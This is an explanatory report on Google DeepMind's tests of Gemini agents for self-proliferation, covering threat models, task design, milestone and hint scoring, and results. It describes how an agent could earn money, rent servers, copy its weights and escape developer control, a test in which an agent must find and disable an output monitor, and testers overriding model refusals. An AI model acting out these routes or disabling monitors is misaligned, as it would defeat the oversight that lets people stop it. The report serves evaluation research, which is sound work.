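# Self-proliferation findings across Google DeepMind's Gemini models

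## What self-proliferation means and why Google tested for it

Self-proliferation is an AI agent's ability to gain resources by itself and use them to keep running, copy itself or improve. These resources are mostly ordinary things such as money, rented computers, and email and payment accounts. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models, tested early Gemini agents for self-proliferation directly, and its later safety assessments cover related abilities. The reason for such tests is the worry that people could lose control of an agent. People can normally stop a misbehaving program by switching off the computer it runs on, but that gets much harder once the program pays for its own computers and runs on many of them.

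### The threat model

A threat model describes the steps by which a harm could come about. The one for self-proliferation dates to May 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed self-proliferation among nine dangerous capabilities. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, describes a model that could earn money independently, for example through online piecework or ransomware, spend it on cloud computing and operate many other AI systems. The model could also break out of the environment in which its developer runs it and copy out its own code and weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model).

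Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, describe the same idea as a loop. An agent earns money and spends it on computing power, which it uses to install copies of itself or produce a better version. The larger group of agents then earns more money, and the cycle starts again. An agent that earns less than its server bill will eventually stop running. As quoted by Pan and colleagues, Google DeepMind's own later description in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison, Catt and colleagues, 2024) has three parts: maintaining a network of AI agents with internet access, acquiring resources, and self-improvement.

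METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was formerly called ARC Evals, uses a closely related concept. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls it "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, use the money to get computing power, install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another, since otherwise it would get stuck at its first failed plan.

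Shevlane and colleagues include escape in their definition, while Kinniment and colleagues deliberately leave it out, because someone might leak or steal the weights and they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk in that case. The difference matters for Gemini, whose weights stay on Google's servers. Pan and colleagues point out that if an agent depends on a developer's server, so does its copy, and both stop when the developer switches the server off. A Gemini agent could therefore make any number of copies of its own software, and Google could still shut them all down. To become independent, it would need either Gemini's weights or a freely downloadable model to run on instead. A test in which a Gemini agent installs a model on a rented server measures a skill that independence would require, but not whether the agent could obtain Gemini's weights.

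Mary Phuong, the first author of Google DeepMind's 2024 study, called self-proliferation "perhaps one of the less likely threat models" in a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*. The case for testing for it anyway rests on the consequences if it happened. Kinniment and colleagues argue that evaluators would then have to consider what a system could accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend money to increase their numbers, write better software for themselves or train more advanced successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do great damage at that scale. A developer could no longer infer much about the limits of the whole group from an estimate of what one copy can do.

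### What the agent would have to do

In practice, the loop consists of many clerical and technical tasks. The agent has to open accounts, which often means first getting an email address and passing the checks websites use to block bots. It has to find paying work or a victim to defraud, then receive and hold the money, for instance in a Bitcoin wallet. It also has to sign up with a cloud provider, authenticate itself to the provider's systems and start a machine large enough for the model it will host.

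Copying adds more steps, which Pan and colleagues split into four: gain access to the target machine, transfer the weights and the agent's code, install and start the model, and start the agent program that queries it. They count a copy as a replica only if it is running, has the same functionality as the original, and keeps working when the original stops. The copy then needs upkeep, such as a script that restarts the agent whenever the server reboots. Improvement also requires machine-learning skill, at least enough to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data).

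An agent that can manage all but one of these tasks cannot self-proliferate alone. However, Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, hired workers or another AI system may supply the missing ability. In an early example involving a hired worker, ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and used it to write deceptive messages to a person on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

### How a language model becomes an agent

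A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program called scaffolding. Kinniment and colleagues describe a typical arrangement. The program sends the model a prompt containing the goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes some reasoning and then one action, such as a command for the computer's command line. The program extracts the action, runs it on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software that testers can wipe afterwards) and adds the result to the prompt. The model receives the longer prompt and produces the next action. This repeats until the agent returns an answer or the testers end the run, for example because the agent is stuck repeating itself. More elaborate scaffolding also includes a web browser, or a way to hand parts of the job to new instances of the model that start with a clean prompt.

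A test result therefore describes the model and its scaffolding together. Better prompts, better tools or further training can make the same model a more capable agent, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that their results put no upper limit on the risk from a particular model. For example, in their tests, the release version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful, completed a few tasks that an earlier version had not, although nobody had trained it for replication.

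Their study set the pattern for later work. The team built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same twelve tasks. The easiest was to search a computer's files for a password. The hardest were to fine-tune a language model to handle longer texts and to obtain a university student's login details with a phishing email (the student had agreed to take part). All twelve were meant to be easier than real replication, so failing most of them was good evidence that an agent could not replicate in the wild, but passing them all would not have shown that it could. The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 runs, all on four tasks: finding the password, placing a phone call through an online service, listing news headlines and looking up a figure on Wikipedia. Among the failures, one agent researched the wrong person for its phishing email, and another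 issued a command that would have shut down its own scaffolding if the real program had been running on that machine. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from autonomous replication, but would not say the same of the next generation of models unless someone tested those models during training.

Google drew on the METR study when testing its first Gemini models. *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (Gemini Team, 2023) cites the study for the tasks on acquiring resources and self-improvement that Google gave its agents.

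### Ability and inclination

In tests like these, a person tells the agent what to do, and the testers record whether it can. Shevlane and colleagues call this capability and distinguish it from propensity, which is whether an agent would do the same thing unasked. Kinniment and colleagues kept the two separate by overriding refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to refuse unethical requests, so the agents sometimes stopped partway through a task. When that happened, an overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence announcing a plan and let the model continue. In one phishing run this happened ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

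Overriding refusals makes sense because a criminal who controls a capable agent can direct it to cause harm, and one who can retrain the model can remove its refusals. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a post on Google DeepMind's blog, offers the rule of thumb that a system should be treated as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its aims are badly off. An agent that lacks the ability is a much smaller worry, whatever its inclinations.

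Inclination is also harder to measure. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of an agent that says it has no objection to being shut down, which is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had a real opportunity to avoid shutdown. A model that can tell a test from real use might also behave well only during the test.

Tests can understate a model's abilities if testers fail to elicit them. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly. A model may therefore fail a task because of poor scaffolding or prompting, so testers have to put real effort into eliciting an ability before they can rule it out.

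*PropensityBench* (2025) has since tested inclination directly, by measuring what models tend to do with dangerous capabilities. It includes self-proliferation as a domain and divides it into seven risk categories. One category is evading detection, for example by hiding resources needed for duplication or disabling the oversight meant to prevent it. An agent could do well on METR's tasks and show no such tendency, or the reverse.

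### Early warning and capability thresholds

Google's stated purpose in testing was early warning. The Gemini Team wrote that its dangerous-capability evaluations would highlight "upcoming areas for safety investment", and Phuong and colleagues presented theirs as groundwork for testing future, more capable models. ARC Evals had already run similar tests on GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. Shevlane and colleagues mention that, in the extreme case, a poorly managed test for self-proliferation could itself lead to actual proliferation. In the METR study, a person often reviewed actions with outside effects before the program executed them.

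For a warning to be useful, developers must decide beforehand what it is a warning of. They do this by setting capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' rules, defines as points at which specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Google sets its own thresholds in the Frontier Safety Framework, its published rules for detecting and handling dangerous model abilities. According to the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, Google first issued the framework in May 2024, and autonomy was among the domains it covered.

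Google's main threshold is the Critical Capability Level (CCL). The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines it as a level at which, without added safeguards, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google analyzes the main ways a model could cause severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities it would need. Google then sets an alert threshold somewhat below the CCL, because a model could otherwise pass the CCL between assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark a lower point where the harm might be significant but not severe. Once a model has reached certain of these levels, Google can consider the model's inclination when judging how much risk remains after safeguards.

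A threshold of this kind describes an ability, and a test score is only a proxy for that ability. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong said the link between the company's tests and its threat models was very rough at the time. She added that the tests were not yet hard enough to show that a model had reached the point of justifying drastic action.

### Where Google publishes its results

The findings on Gemini are spread across several kinds of document. Technical reports are the longest. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares them to academic papers and says they cover a model's capabilities, limitations and benchmark performance. Model cards are shorter summaries of essential information, including known limitations and safety performance, and Google may revise them after release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says the company will publish a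 detailed technical report only once per model family.

A safety report covers only the Frontier Safety Framework. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, begins with the risks that Google identified and the threat model for each, then describes the tests and gives a verdict on every CCL. According to Google DeepMind's website, the safety reports contain the full results of these evaluations and the model cards summarize them. Not every model has its own report. For the frontier safety assessment, Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report.

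Fortune reported an AI governance expert's concern that, under this arrangement of one full report per family, Google might stop releasing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave quite differently from the original model. The concern applies to self-proliferation too, because fine-tuning and scaffolding can greatly change an agent's abilities. Gemini 1.0 predates both the framework and the safety reports, so its self-proliferation results first appeared as a brief entry in the technical report, and the March 2024 study later gave the details.

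## Gemini 1.0: the 2024 tests and their scoring by milestones and hints

Google released Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 and tested it for dangerous capabilities in January 2024. Phuong and colleagues published the details on March 21. They tested agents running on two versions of the model, Pro and the larger Ultra. The tests covered self-proliferation, persuasion and deception, cyber-security, and self-reasoning, which is a model's ability to reason about itself and change the software around it. They found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities in any of these areas, but they flagged early warning signs. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.0 had already stated that the agents were not close to succeeding on most of the self-proliferation tasks.

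### What the agents had to do

The British government hosts a collection that includes a public version of the tests. The guide to that version, *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, lists ten tasks. Five are setting up an email account, installing a Bitcoin wallet, tracking an employee, building a product and getting a celebrity endorsement. In her talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong explained that the product should be something people would pay for, and that the agent gets the endorsement by editing a podcast so that a celebrity seems to ask for donations on the agent's behalf.

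Pan and colleagues describe two more tasks, which concern the software an agent would need in order to run elsewhere. In one, the agent installs Mistral 7B, a small language model that anyone can download, on a machine in Google's cloud and uses it to answer a simple question. In the other, it downloads natbot, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a web browser, and adapts it to work with a model already on the machine.

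The remaining three are machine-learning tasks, which correspond to self-improvement in the threat model. One is about inference efficiency, or running a model with less time or computing power. Another is about distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. The third requires the agent to implement a research paper from scratch.

Pan and colleagues also mention a task outside the list of ten, called Worm. The agent had to write and run a program that spreads to undefended machines on the same network, calling a language model to find weaknesses and write attack code. Google's team found it hard to define milestones for Worm because so much depends on the model the worm calls. That difficulty may be why Google's later score tables cover only ten tasks.

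Google chose the tasks to cover the functions an agent would need to proliferate, and the skills behind those functions. No single task covers the whole loop of earning, buying, copying and improving, so an agent could pass all ten without ever paying for the server it runs on. The tests could also understate an agent's abilities. In a review of the study, *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, Listwan (2024) notes that the list is not exhaustive and that much simpler tasks might achieve parts of self-proliferation. For example, an agent that fails to build a product might still find an easier way to get money.

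The agent demonstrated in Phuong's talk used a text-based browser, which turns each web page into a list of elements that the model can read and select. In the public version of the tests, the agent also has a command line. By default, a person must approve every action, because an agent with unlimited web access could otherwise send spam, download something malicious or delete files.

### End-to-end success and milestones

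The simplest score is the end-to-end success rate, which is the fraction of runs in which the agent completes the whole task. For a weak agent this is nearly always zero, which is hard to interpret. An agent with a 1% chance of success per run will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time, so ten runs would seldom distinguish it from an agent that cannot do the task at all. If the chance of success in one run is p, testers need 1/p runs on average to see a single success, which quickly becomes impractical when each run is long. However, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, point out that even a small chance of success may be unacceptable for a dangerous task, so testers need a way to estimate it.

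Phuong and colleagues therefore split the tasks into milestones, intermediate steps that testers score separately. The Bitcoin task, for example, has three: download the software, create a wallet and generate an address. The testers do not have to wait for the agent to reach the third milestone by itself. They set up the computer as if the agent had already completed the first two, using a solution that a person wrote beforehand, and run the agent from there. After several runs of each milestone, they multiply the success rates:

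P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) means the chance that the agent passes the second milestone once the first is complete.

In this invented example, the task of getting a language model running on a rented server has four milestones.

| Milestone | Chance of success | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open an account with a cloud provider | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Start a suitable machine | 0.5 | 1 |
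| Transfer the model's weights | 0.5 | 1 |
| Get the model to answer a question | 0.25 | 2 |
| Whole task | 0.05 | 4.3 |

The chance of completing the whole task is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05, so a success takes about 20 attempts on average. The agent has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and it needs 59 attempts to raise that chance to 95%.

The last column expresses the same gap in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An agent that succeeds with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits short of certain success, so an agent that succeeds half the time is one bit short, and one that succeeds a quarter of the time is two bits short. For the whole task, the gap is log₂(20), or 4.3 bits. Because the milestones' chances multiply to give the overall chance, their bits add up to the total gap, and the last milestone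 accounts for nearly half of it. If a better agent had a chance of 0.5 at that milestone, the gap would shrink by one bit and the overall chance would double to 0.1.

Milestones also make the estimate more precise. With ten runs of the whole task in this example, the standard error (roughly, the typical size of the error) is about 7 percentage points, which is more than the 5% the testers are trying to measure. With ten runs of each milestone, it falls to about 4 points. This takes only modestly more work, because each run covers only part of the task. Højmark and colleagues prove that milestones improve precision in general, as long as the agent must pass every one in order.

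If the agent can never transfer the weights, the third chance is 0 instead of 0.5, and its chance of completing the whole task is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0 × 0.25 = 0. Neither more attempts nor improvement on the other three milestones can raise that chance, and the gap in bits becomes infinite. But because the testers start the agent fresh at every milestone, it can still pass the other three, and a simple count would then give it a score of 75%.

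Repeated failures do not prove that an agent has no chance of success. An agent with a 25% chance of passing a milestone will still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Højmark and colleagues mention that Phuong and colleagues combined the milestone rates with a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior assumption and updates it with the results. Such a method does not lower the estimate to exactly zero. For example, if testers begin by treating all success rates as equally likely, ten failures in ten runs give an estimate of 1 in 12. This avoids wrongly implying that success is impossible, but it still cannot distinguish an agent that can nearly pass the milestone from one that is far from passing it.

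### Hints, counted in bits

When an agent had failed a milestone in all ten of its unguided runs, the testers measured how much human help it would need, using a method they called expert best-of-N. At each step, they sampled several possible next actions from the model and ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each. An expert read down the list and picked the first action that seemed likely to make progress, which the program then executed. A hint in this method was therefore a choice among actions the model had proposed.

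The testers counted these hints in bits. If the expert picks the suggestion in position i on the list, the hint counts as log₂(i(i+1)) bits, which is 1 bit for the first suggestion, 2.6 for the second, 3.6 for the third and 6.8 for the tenth. The formula is equivalent to assuming that the right action has a 1/2 chance of being first on the list, a 1/6 chance of being second, a 1/12 chance of being third and so on. These chances add up to 1 over an endless list, and the number of bits is the amount of information needed to identify one position on it.

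In another invented example, an agent completes a milestone in three steps, and the expert picks its first, third and second suggestions in turn. The help comes to 1 + 3.6 + 2.6 = 7.2 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 144, that the agent would have completed the milestone unaided. A stronger agent would tend to put useful actions nearer the top of its lists and would need fewer bits of help.

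Sometimes no suggestion on the list is useful. As a last resort, Phuong explained in her talk, a person demonstrates a solution and the testers measure the probability that the agent assigns to it. The resulting gap can be very large, because the model gets credit only for that one solution even if many others would work.

Phuong hoped that these methods together would give a fairly continuous measure instead of an ordinary test's yes or no. Google could then plot the number of bits over time and predict when agents would start to pass. She called this the "time to trigger" and said that very little work had been done on measuring it. The continuous measure is the most valuable part of the design for early warning, because a score of zero out of ten looks the same whether success is six months or ten years away.

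### How Gemini 1.0 scored

*Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak, Sessa and colleagues, 2024), a report on Google's freely downloadable Gemma models, repeated the Gemini 1.0 figures a few months later. It reports that the agent that ran on Gemini 1.0 Ultra completed none of the ten tasks end to end. The agent passed every milestone on one task and 16 of the 45 milestones overall, or 36%. Gemini 1.5 Pro later reached 56%. An expert would have had to supply 13,026 bits of help for the Gemini 1.0 Ultra agent to complete all ten tasks.

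The agent could pass every milestone of a task without ever completing the task, probably because the testers ran the milestones separately. If a task has three milestones and the agent passes each of them 30% of the time, ten runs per milestone will very likely include a success on each. But the chance of passing all three in a row is only 2.7%, so ten runs of the whole task would produce no success about three times out of four. Pan and colleagues report that OpenAI later saw a similar pattern in its own tests of model autonomy, where its models did well on subtasks but failed the main tasks.

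The total of 13,026 bits averages about 1,300 per task. Read as a probability, that average would be one chance in a number with almost 400 digits, which is meaningless as a forecast. The total also seems too large to have come mainly from experts picking suggestions. At 6.8 bits for a tenth suggestion, an expert would have to choose the tenth about 190 times in every task. Much of the total may come from the written demonstrations, though *Gemma 2* gives only the sum. The figure is more useful for comparing models on the same tasks than for judging how far a model is from success.

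Listwan writes that the models could create Bitcoin wallet addresses and email accounts and navigate websites. Since Ultra completed no task end to end, these must have been partial successes, perhaps from a starting point the testers had prepared. Riviere and colleagues call the Bitcoin wallet the easiest of the ten tasks.

In passages that Pan and colleagues quote, Google's testers wrote that both agents did poorly on Worm. One agent got stuck in a loop, another just tried to log in to other machines, and they also made up facts. The worms that Pro and Ultra wrote were "non-trivial", but they relied on guesses about the target's weakness instead of systematic investigation, and they contained errors of logic. METR had seen loops and made-up facts in its agents the year before. Failures like these suggest that the agents lacked persistence and care more than any particular piece of knowledge.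 This matters for forecasting because a general improvement in reliability would raise the success rate at every milestone. In the invented server task, raising each of the four chances by a fifth would roughly double the chance of completing the task.

The study's self-reasoning tests are relevant because, in the worst case, a self-proliferating agent would work around its own restrictions. In one test, the agent has to write an angry email that contains a swear word, while a monitor blocks swear words in its output. To succeed, it must realize that the monitor exists and disable it. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.0 concluded that the models were generally incapable of noticing such opportunities without hints. Listwan adds that when the models did modify themselves, they showed no caution about changes that could break them. Such an agent would be unlikely to keep itself running,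 even with an email account and a wallet.

The warning signs that Phuong and colleagues flagged were not specific to self-proliferation, and according to Listwan, persuasion and deception were the most mature abilities they tested. Concern about self-proliferation was based on the models' partial successes and on how soon they might fully succeed, which Google had hired eight forecasters to estimate.

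### How far to trust the scores

The scoring method depends on several assumptions. Højmark and colleagues, a team of independent researchers and staff of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tested some of these assumptions in the summer of 2024. They used ten tasks that an agent could complete, so that they could compare each estimate with the true success rate. The tasks, most of them from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems in a fixed sequence. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, or on GPT-3.5 for some of the easier tasks, attempted the whole tasks and the milestones 100 times each.

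The researchers then graded the whole runs in two ways. First, they counted a run as a success only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in the right order. The milestone method worked well under this rule, and the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. Then they counted any run with the right final answer as a success, which is what matters in the real world. Under this second rule, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it.

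The reason is that agents can reach the goal by routes the testers did not foresee. In Google's product-building task, for example, the second milestone is signing up for Spoonacular, an online service, and the third is installing Flask, software for making websites. An agent could do these in the opposite order. Milestones suit the Bitcoin task better, since an agent cannot create a wallet before downloading the software. But open-ended tasks usually allow many solutions, and Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as tasks become more complex. It makes agents look less capable than they are, which is a worse error in a safety test than overestimating them.

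The formula assumes that how the agent completed earlier milestones does not affect its chance of passing later ones. It does not require the steps to be strictly independent, because each factor is already the chance of passing a milestone given that the earlier ones are complete. A real agent might stumble through the first milestone and leave the wrong version of a program on the machine, which causes problems later. Starting from a person's tidy solution hides such problems. It can also lower the agent's chances, if the agent would have learned something useful by doing the work itself. For comparison, Højmark and colleagues started later milestones from the agent's own successful runs. In one of their tasks, the true success rate was 1%. The estimate was 0.1% from the agent's own runs and 4.3% with a human-written solution to the first milestone, so neither starting point was reliable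 for that task.

Counting milestones passed also has the weakness that the result depends on how testers divide the tasks. The celebrity endorsement task has at least seven milestones in the public version and the Bitcoin wallet task has three, so the endorsement carries more than twice the weight in Ultra's 16 out of 45. If Google had split an easy step into three, the percentage would have gone up without any change in the agent. The count is therefore best for comparing models on an identical set of tasks, which is how *Gemma 2* uses it.

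Later researchers have scored partial progress differently. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a framework for testing agents that converse with a user, also defines milestones as key events that must happen, such as turning on the Wi-Fi. A language model checks which milestones the agent has achieved by the end of a conversation. The agent's score on each task is its best result over several attempts, and these scores are averaged over all tasks. An agent that achieves one, three and two of four milestones in three attempts would score 75% on that task. This method does not estimate the chance of completing the task, so it avoids the false precision of multiplying rates together, but it also doesn't show how many attempts a complete success would take, which is what Google wanted to know.

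The hint scoring did worse than the milestones when Højmark and colleagues tested it. Its estimates showed little correlation with the true success rates and were always too low. One cause is that even the first suggestion on the list adds 1 bit, as if the agent had only an even chance of choosing it. If a task has 20 steps so simple that the agent would get every one right, the expert picks the first suggestion each time, the total is 20 bits, and the implied chance of success is about one in a million. A long easy task can therefore get the same score as a short hard one.

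Hint scores also vary with the helper. The expert has to judge which action will make progress, and two experts may disagree. If one accepts the second suggestion and another waits for the fifth, the step adds 2.6 bits to the score with the first expert and 4.9 with the second. Over 50 such steps, the same agent on the same task would score about 130 bits with one and 245 with the other. Experts also have to read several suggestions at every step, so repeating the exercise with many experts would take a lot of their time. A fall in the bit count between two models is good evidence of progress only if it is larger than the difference between helpers, or if the same people helped both models.

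These problems probably don't affect the verdict on Gemini 1.0 much. Ultra completed none of the ten tasks and failed 29 of the 45 milestones. These results don't depend on the formula, and they are enough to support the conclusion that Ultra was far from most of its goals. The errors matter more for the forecasting that Phuong had in mind. If the method always overstates the distance to success, Google could see a reassuringly large gap in bits shortly before an agent begins to pass.

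The Gemini 1.0 scores are also best read as a minimum, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model could do. Phuong said in July 2024 that her team had recently begun deliberately trying to raise the results and had gained roughly another 30% within a few weeks. She did not say whether the self-proliferation tests were among those that improved. Pan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies, including Google's, failed to bring out the models' full abilities, but they say they could not find out why because of the lack of openness about scaffolding and task settings. A large gain from a few weeks' work would fit their suspicion, but it would not enable an agent that passes a third of its milestones to complete the tasks unless the remaining failures all had the same simple cause.

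### How outsiders received the study

The first reactions online were mostly about openness. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind*, a forum post from the day the study came out, welcomed that Google DeepMind was finally discussing its dangerous-capability tests, and in detail, but noted that it had not yet committed to particular safety measures or release decisions depending on the results. When the company later put test materials online, a commenter praised the release because outsiders could now examine the tests and other developers could adopt or improve them.

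The criticism in the same discussion concerned other parts of the study. One commenter called the work useful but thought the vulnerability-detection tests, in which a model has to spot security flaws in source code, had problems large enough that Google should probably have left them out. The commenter was less sure about the persuasion tests but would have been tempted to put them in an appendix, arguing that an AI acting mostly on its own would have to decide whom to influence and what to persuade them of, whereas the tests specified both in advance. Someone who had worked on the tests replied that a human would make those decisions in other scenarios. This person was also skeptical of how much anyone could conclude from the results, but considered them well worth reporting.

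In one persuasion test, Gemini 1.0 Pro got 43% of participants to click a suspicious link, while Ultra got only 18% to do so, even though Ultra is the more capable model, according to *Gemma 2*. One of the Gemini 1.0 study's authors, speaking only for themselves, thought that factors other than ability were driving many of the persuasion results. In the link test, for instance, a model could do surprisingly well just by repeating its request. The self-proliferation tasks are less open to this objection because their outcomes can be checked directly, such as whether a wallet exists at the end of the run. Højmark and colleagues criticized the scoring of these tasks in detail a few months later.

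In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (October 2024), Shah, Farquhar and Dragan described the study as the broadest suite of dangerous-capability tests published so far. They also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it had influenced the design of tests at other organizations. All three co-wrote the study, so this is the team's view of its own work, but others did take up the tests. The British government hosts a public version with all ten tasks, both whole and split into milestones. Its maintainers keep the solutions and hints in an encrypted archive so that they don't enter future models' training data and spoil the results. They removed the expert best-of-N mode because it was broken. Researchers can run the milestone tests in this version on any model, but they would have to repair the hint scoring to check figures such as Ultra's 13,026 bits.

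## Gemini 1.5: more milestones passed, no task completed

Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, a week after rolling out Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The first version was 1.5 Pro, a mid-size model. In *Our next-generation model*, Google CEO Sundar Pichai and Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis wrote that it performed about as well as Ultra while using less computing power. It could also take in up to 1 million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, compared with 32,000 for Gemini 1.0. This could help an agent, because its prompt grows with every action. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent with room for 32,000 runs out after 32 steps, and its scaffolding then has to discard or summarize earlier steps.

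Hassabis wrote that Google had done extensive evaluations in areas including content safety and representational harms (such as worse results for some demographic groups), but he did not mention self-proliferation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI releases, found that the technical report's safety section gave no new detail on methods and mostly stated that Google had followed its procedure.

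### The May results

The technical report more than doubled in length between late April and early May, according to the newsletter article *Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research*. The version Google published in May included self-proliferation results, which Mowshowitz discussed in *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, a section-by-section review.

The results came from what Google calls assurance evaluations. A department separate from the model's developers runs these tests and withholds the test data from the developers. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the tests covered self-proliferation, hacking, finding flaws in code, persuasion, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Self-reasoning, which Google had tested in Gemini 1.0, is not on the list that Mowshowitz quotes.

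Mowshowitz reported that Gemini 1.5 passed substantially more milestones, with a 56% success rate, but still completed no task end to end. *Gemma 2* gives the detailed scores, along with results for Google's downloadable model Gemma 2 27B on the same ten tasks.

| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed end to end | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tasks with every milestone passed | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
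| Milestones passed | 16 of 45 (36%) | 25 of 45 (56%) | 22 of 45 (49%) |
| Expert help needed for all tasks | 13,026 bits | 11,046 bits | 12,462 bits |

Luck probably explains part of the difference between Ultra and 1.5 Pro. An agent with a 7% chance of passing a milestone in one run has about even odds of passing it at least once in ten runs, so a few milestones could easily change from failed to passed without any change in ability. But a gain of nine milestones is probably too large to be only luck.

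The expert help needed fell by only 15% from Ultra to 1.5 Pro, while the number of failed milestones fell by almost a third, from 29 to 20. Since the testers gave hints only on milestones the agent had failed, the help averaged about 450 bits per failed milestone for Ultra and 550 for 1.5 Pro. The most likely explanation is that the additional milestones 1.5 Pro passed were mostly ones Ultra had nearly passed, so those it still failed were harder. But hint scores also vary with the helper, which alone could explain a 15% difference.

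Google's hacking tests in *Gemma 2* show a similar pattern. The agent has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. On the easier set, InterCode-CTF, 1.5 Pro solved 62 of 76 challenges, up from 28 for Ultra. On Google's own set, 1.5 Pro solved four of 13, only one more than Ultra. Neither model solved any of the 13 challenges based on Hack the Box, a website for practicing hacking.

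Gemma 2 27B is relevant to the threat model because anyone can download its weights, so Google could not shut down every copy as it could with a Gemini agent. It came within three milestones of Gemini 1.5 Pro and passed six more than Ultra, which had been Google's largest model a few months earlier. The practical risk was still low, since Gemma could not complete even the Bitcoin wallet task. But the result suggests that securing Gemini's weights would not delay self-proliferation for long if downloadable models stayed this close behind.

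### Whether more attempts would help

Mowshowitz remarked that "in theory with enough attempts it could get interesting", because 1.5 Pro had passed every milestone on some tasks and 56% of milestones overall. Agents can make many attempts cheaply, and one success may be enough to produce a running copy. He may be right, depending on what the 56% measures.

Suppose the agent has a 56% chance of passing any given step at the first attempt, and that each step succeeds or fails independently. Its chance of passing k steps in a row is then 0.56ᵏ, and it needs 1/0.56ᵏ tries on average. For five steps the chance is 5.5%, or about 18 tries. For ten steps it is 0.3%, or about 330 tries, which an agent could still make if it were able to run all day.

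These figures assume that the agent starts over after every failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show how much such figures depend on what a failed attempt erases. An agent that fails to start a rented server may still have its cloud account and its money, so it can continue from there. Each step then takes 1/0.56, or about 1.8, attempts on average. The last two columns below count attempts at single steps instead of full tries so that the two cases can be compared.

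| Steps in the task | Full tries needed | Single-step attempts, starting over after each failure | Single-step attempts, keeping all progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 39 | 9 |
| 10 | 330 | 750 | 18 |

The difference is even greater when success is rare. If an agent has a small chance p of passing each of k milestones, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find that its chance of finishing within B single-step attempts is roughly Bpᵏ if it must start over and (Bp)ᵏ/k! if it keeps its progress. For a task with four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance for an agent that starts over and multiplies it by 16 for one that keeps its progress. Real agents probably fall in between. A wallet stays on the disk after a failed run, but a provider may ban an account, and an agent can break the machine it is working on.

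The scores in *Gemma 2* suggest that 56% is the share of milestones the agent passed (25 of 45), not the success rate per attempt that the arithmetic above assumes. With ten runs per milestone, as in the Gemini 1.0 tests, an agent with a 56% chance of success on every attempt would fail all ten runs at any given milestone only 0.03% of the time, so it would almost certainly have passed all 45. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed 20, so if Google again used ten runs, it must have been much better at some milestones than at others.

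*Gemma 2* refers readers to the earlier study for its methods but does not state the number of runs for 1.5 Pro. If each milestone was run only once, 56% would be a fair estimate of the average success rate per attempt. The evidence favors reading 56% as the share of milestones that the model could pass at all, but does not quite settle the question.

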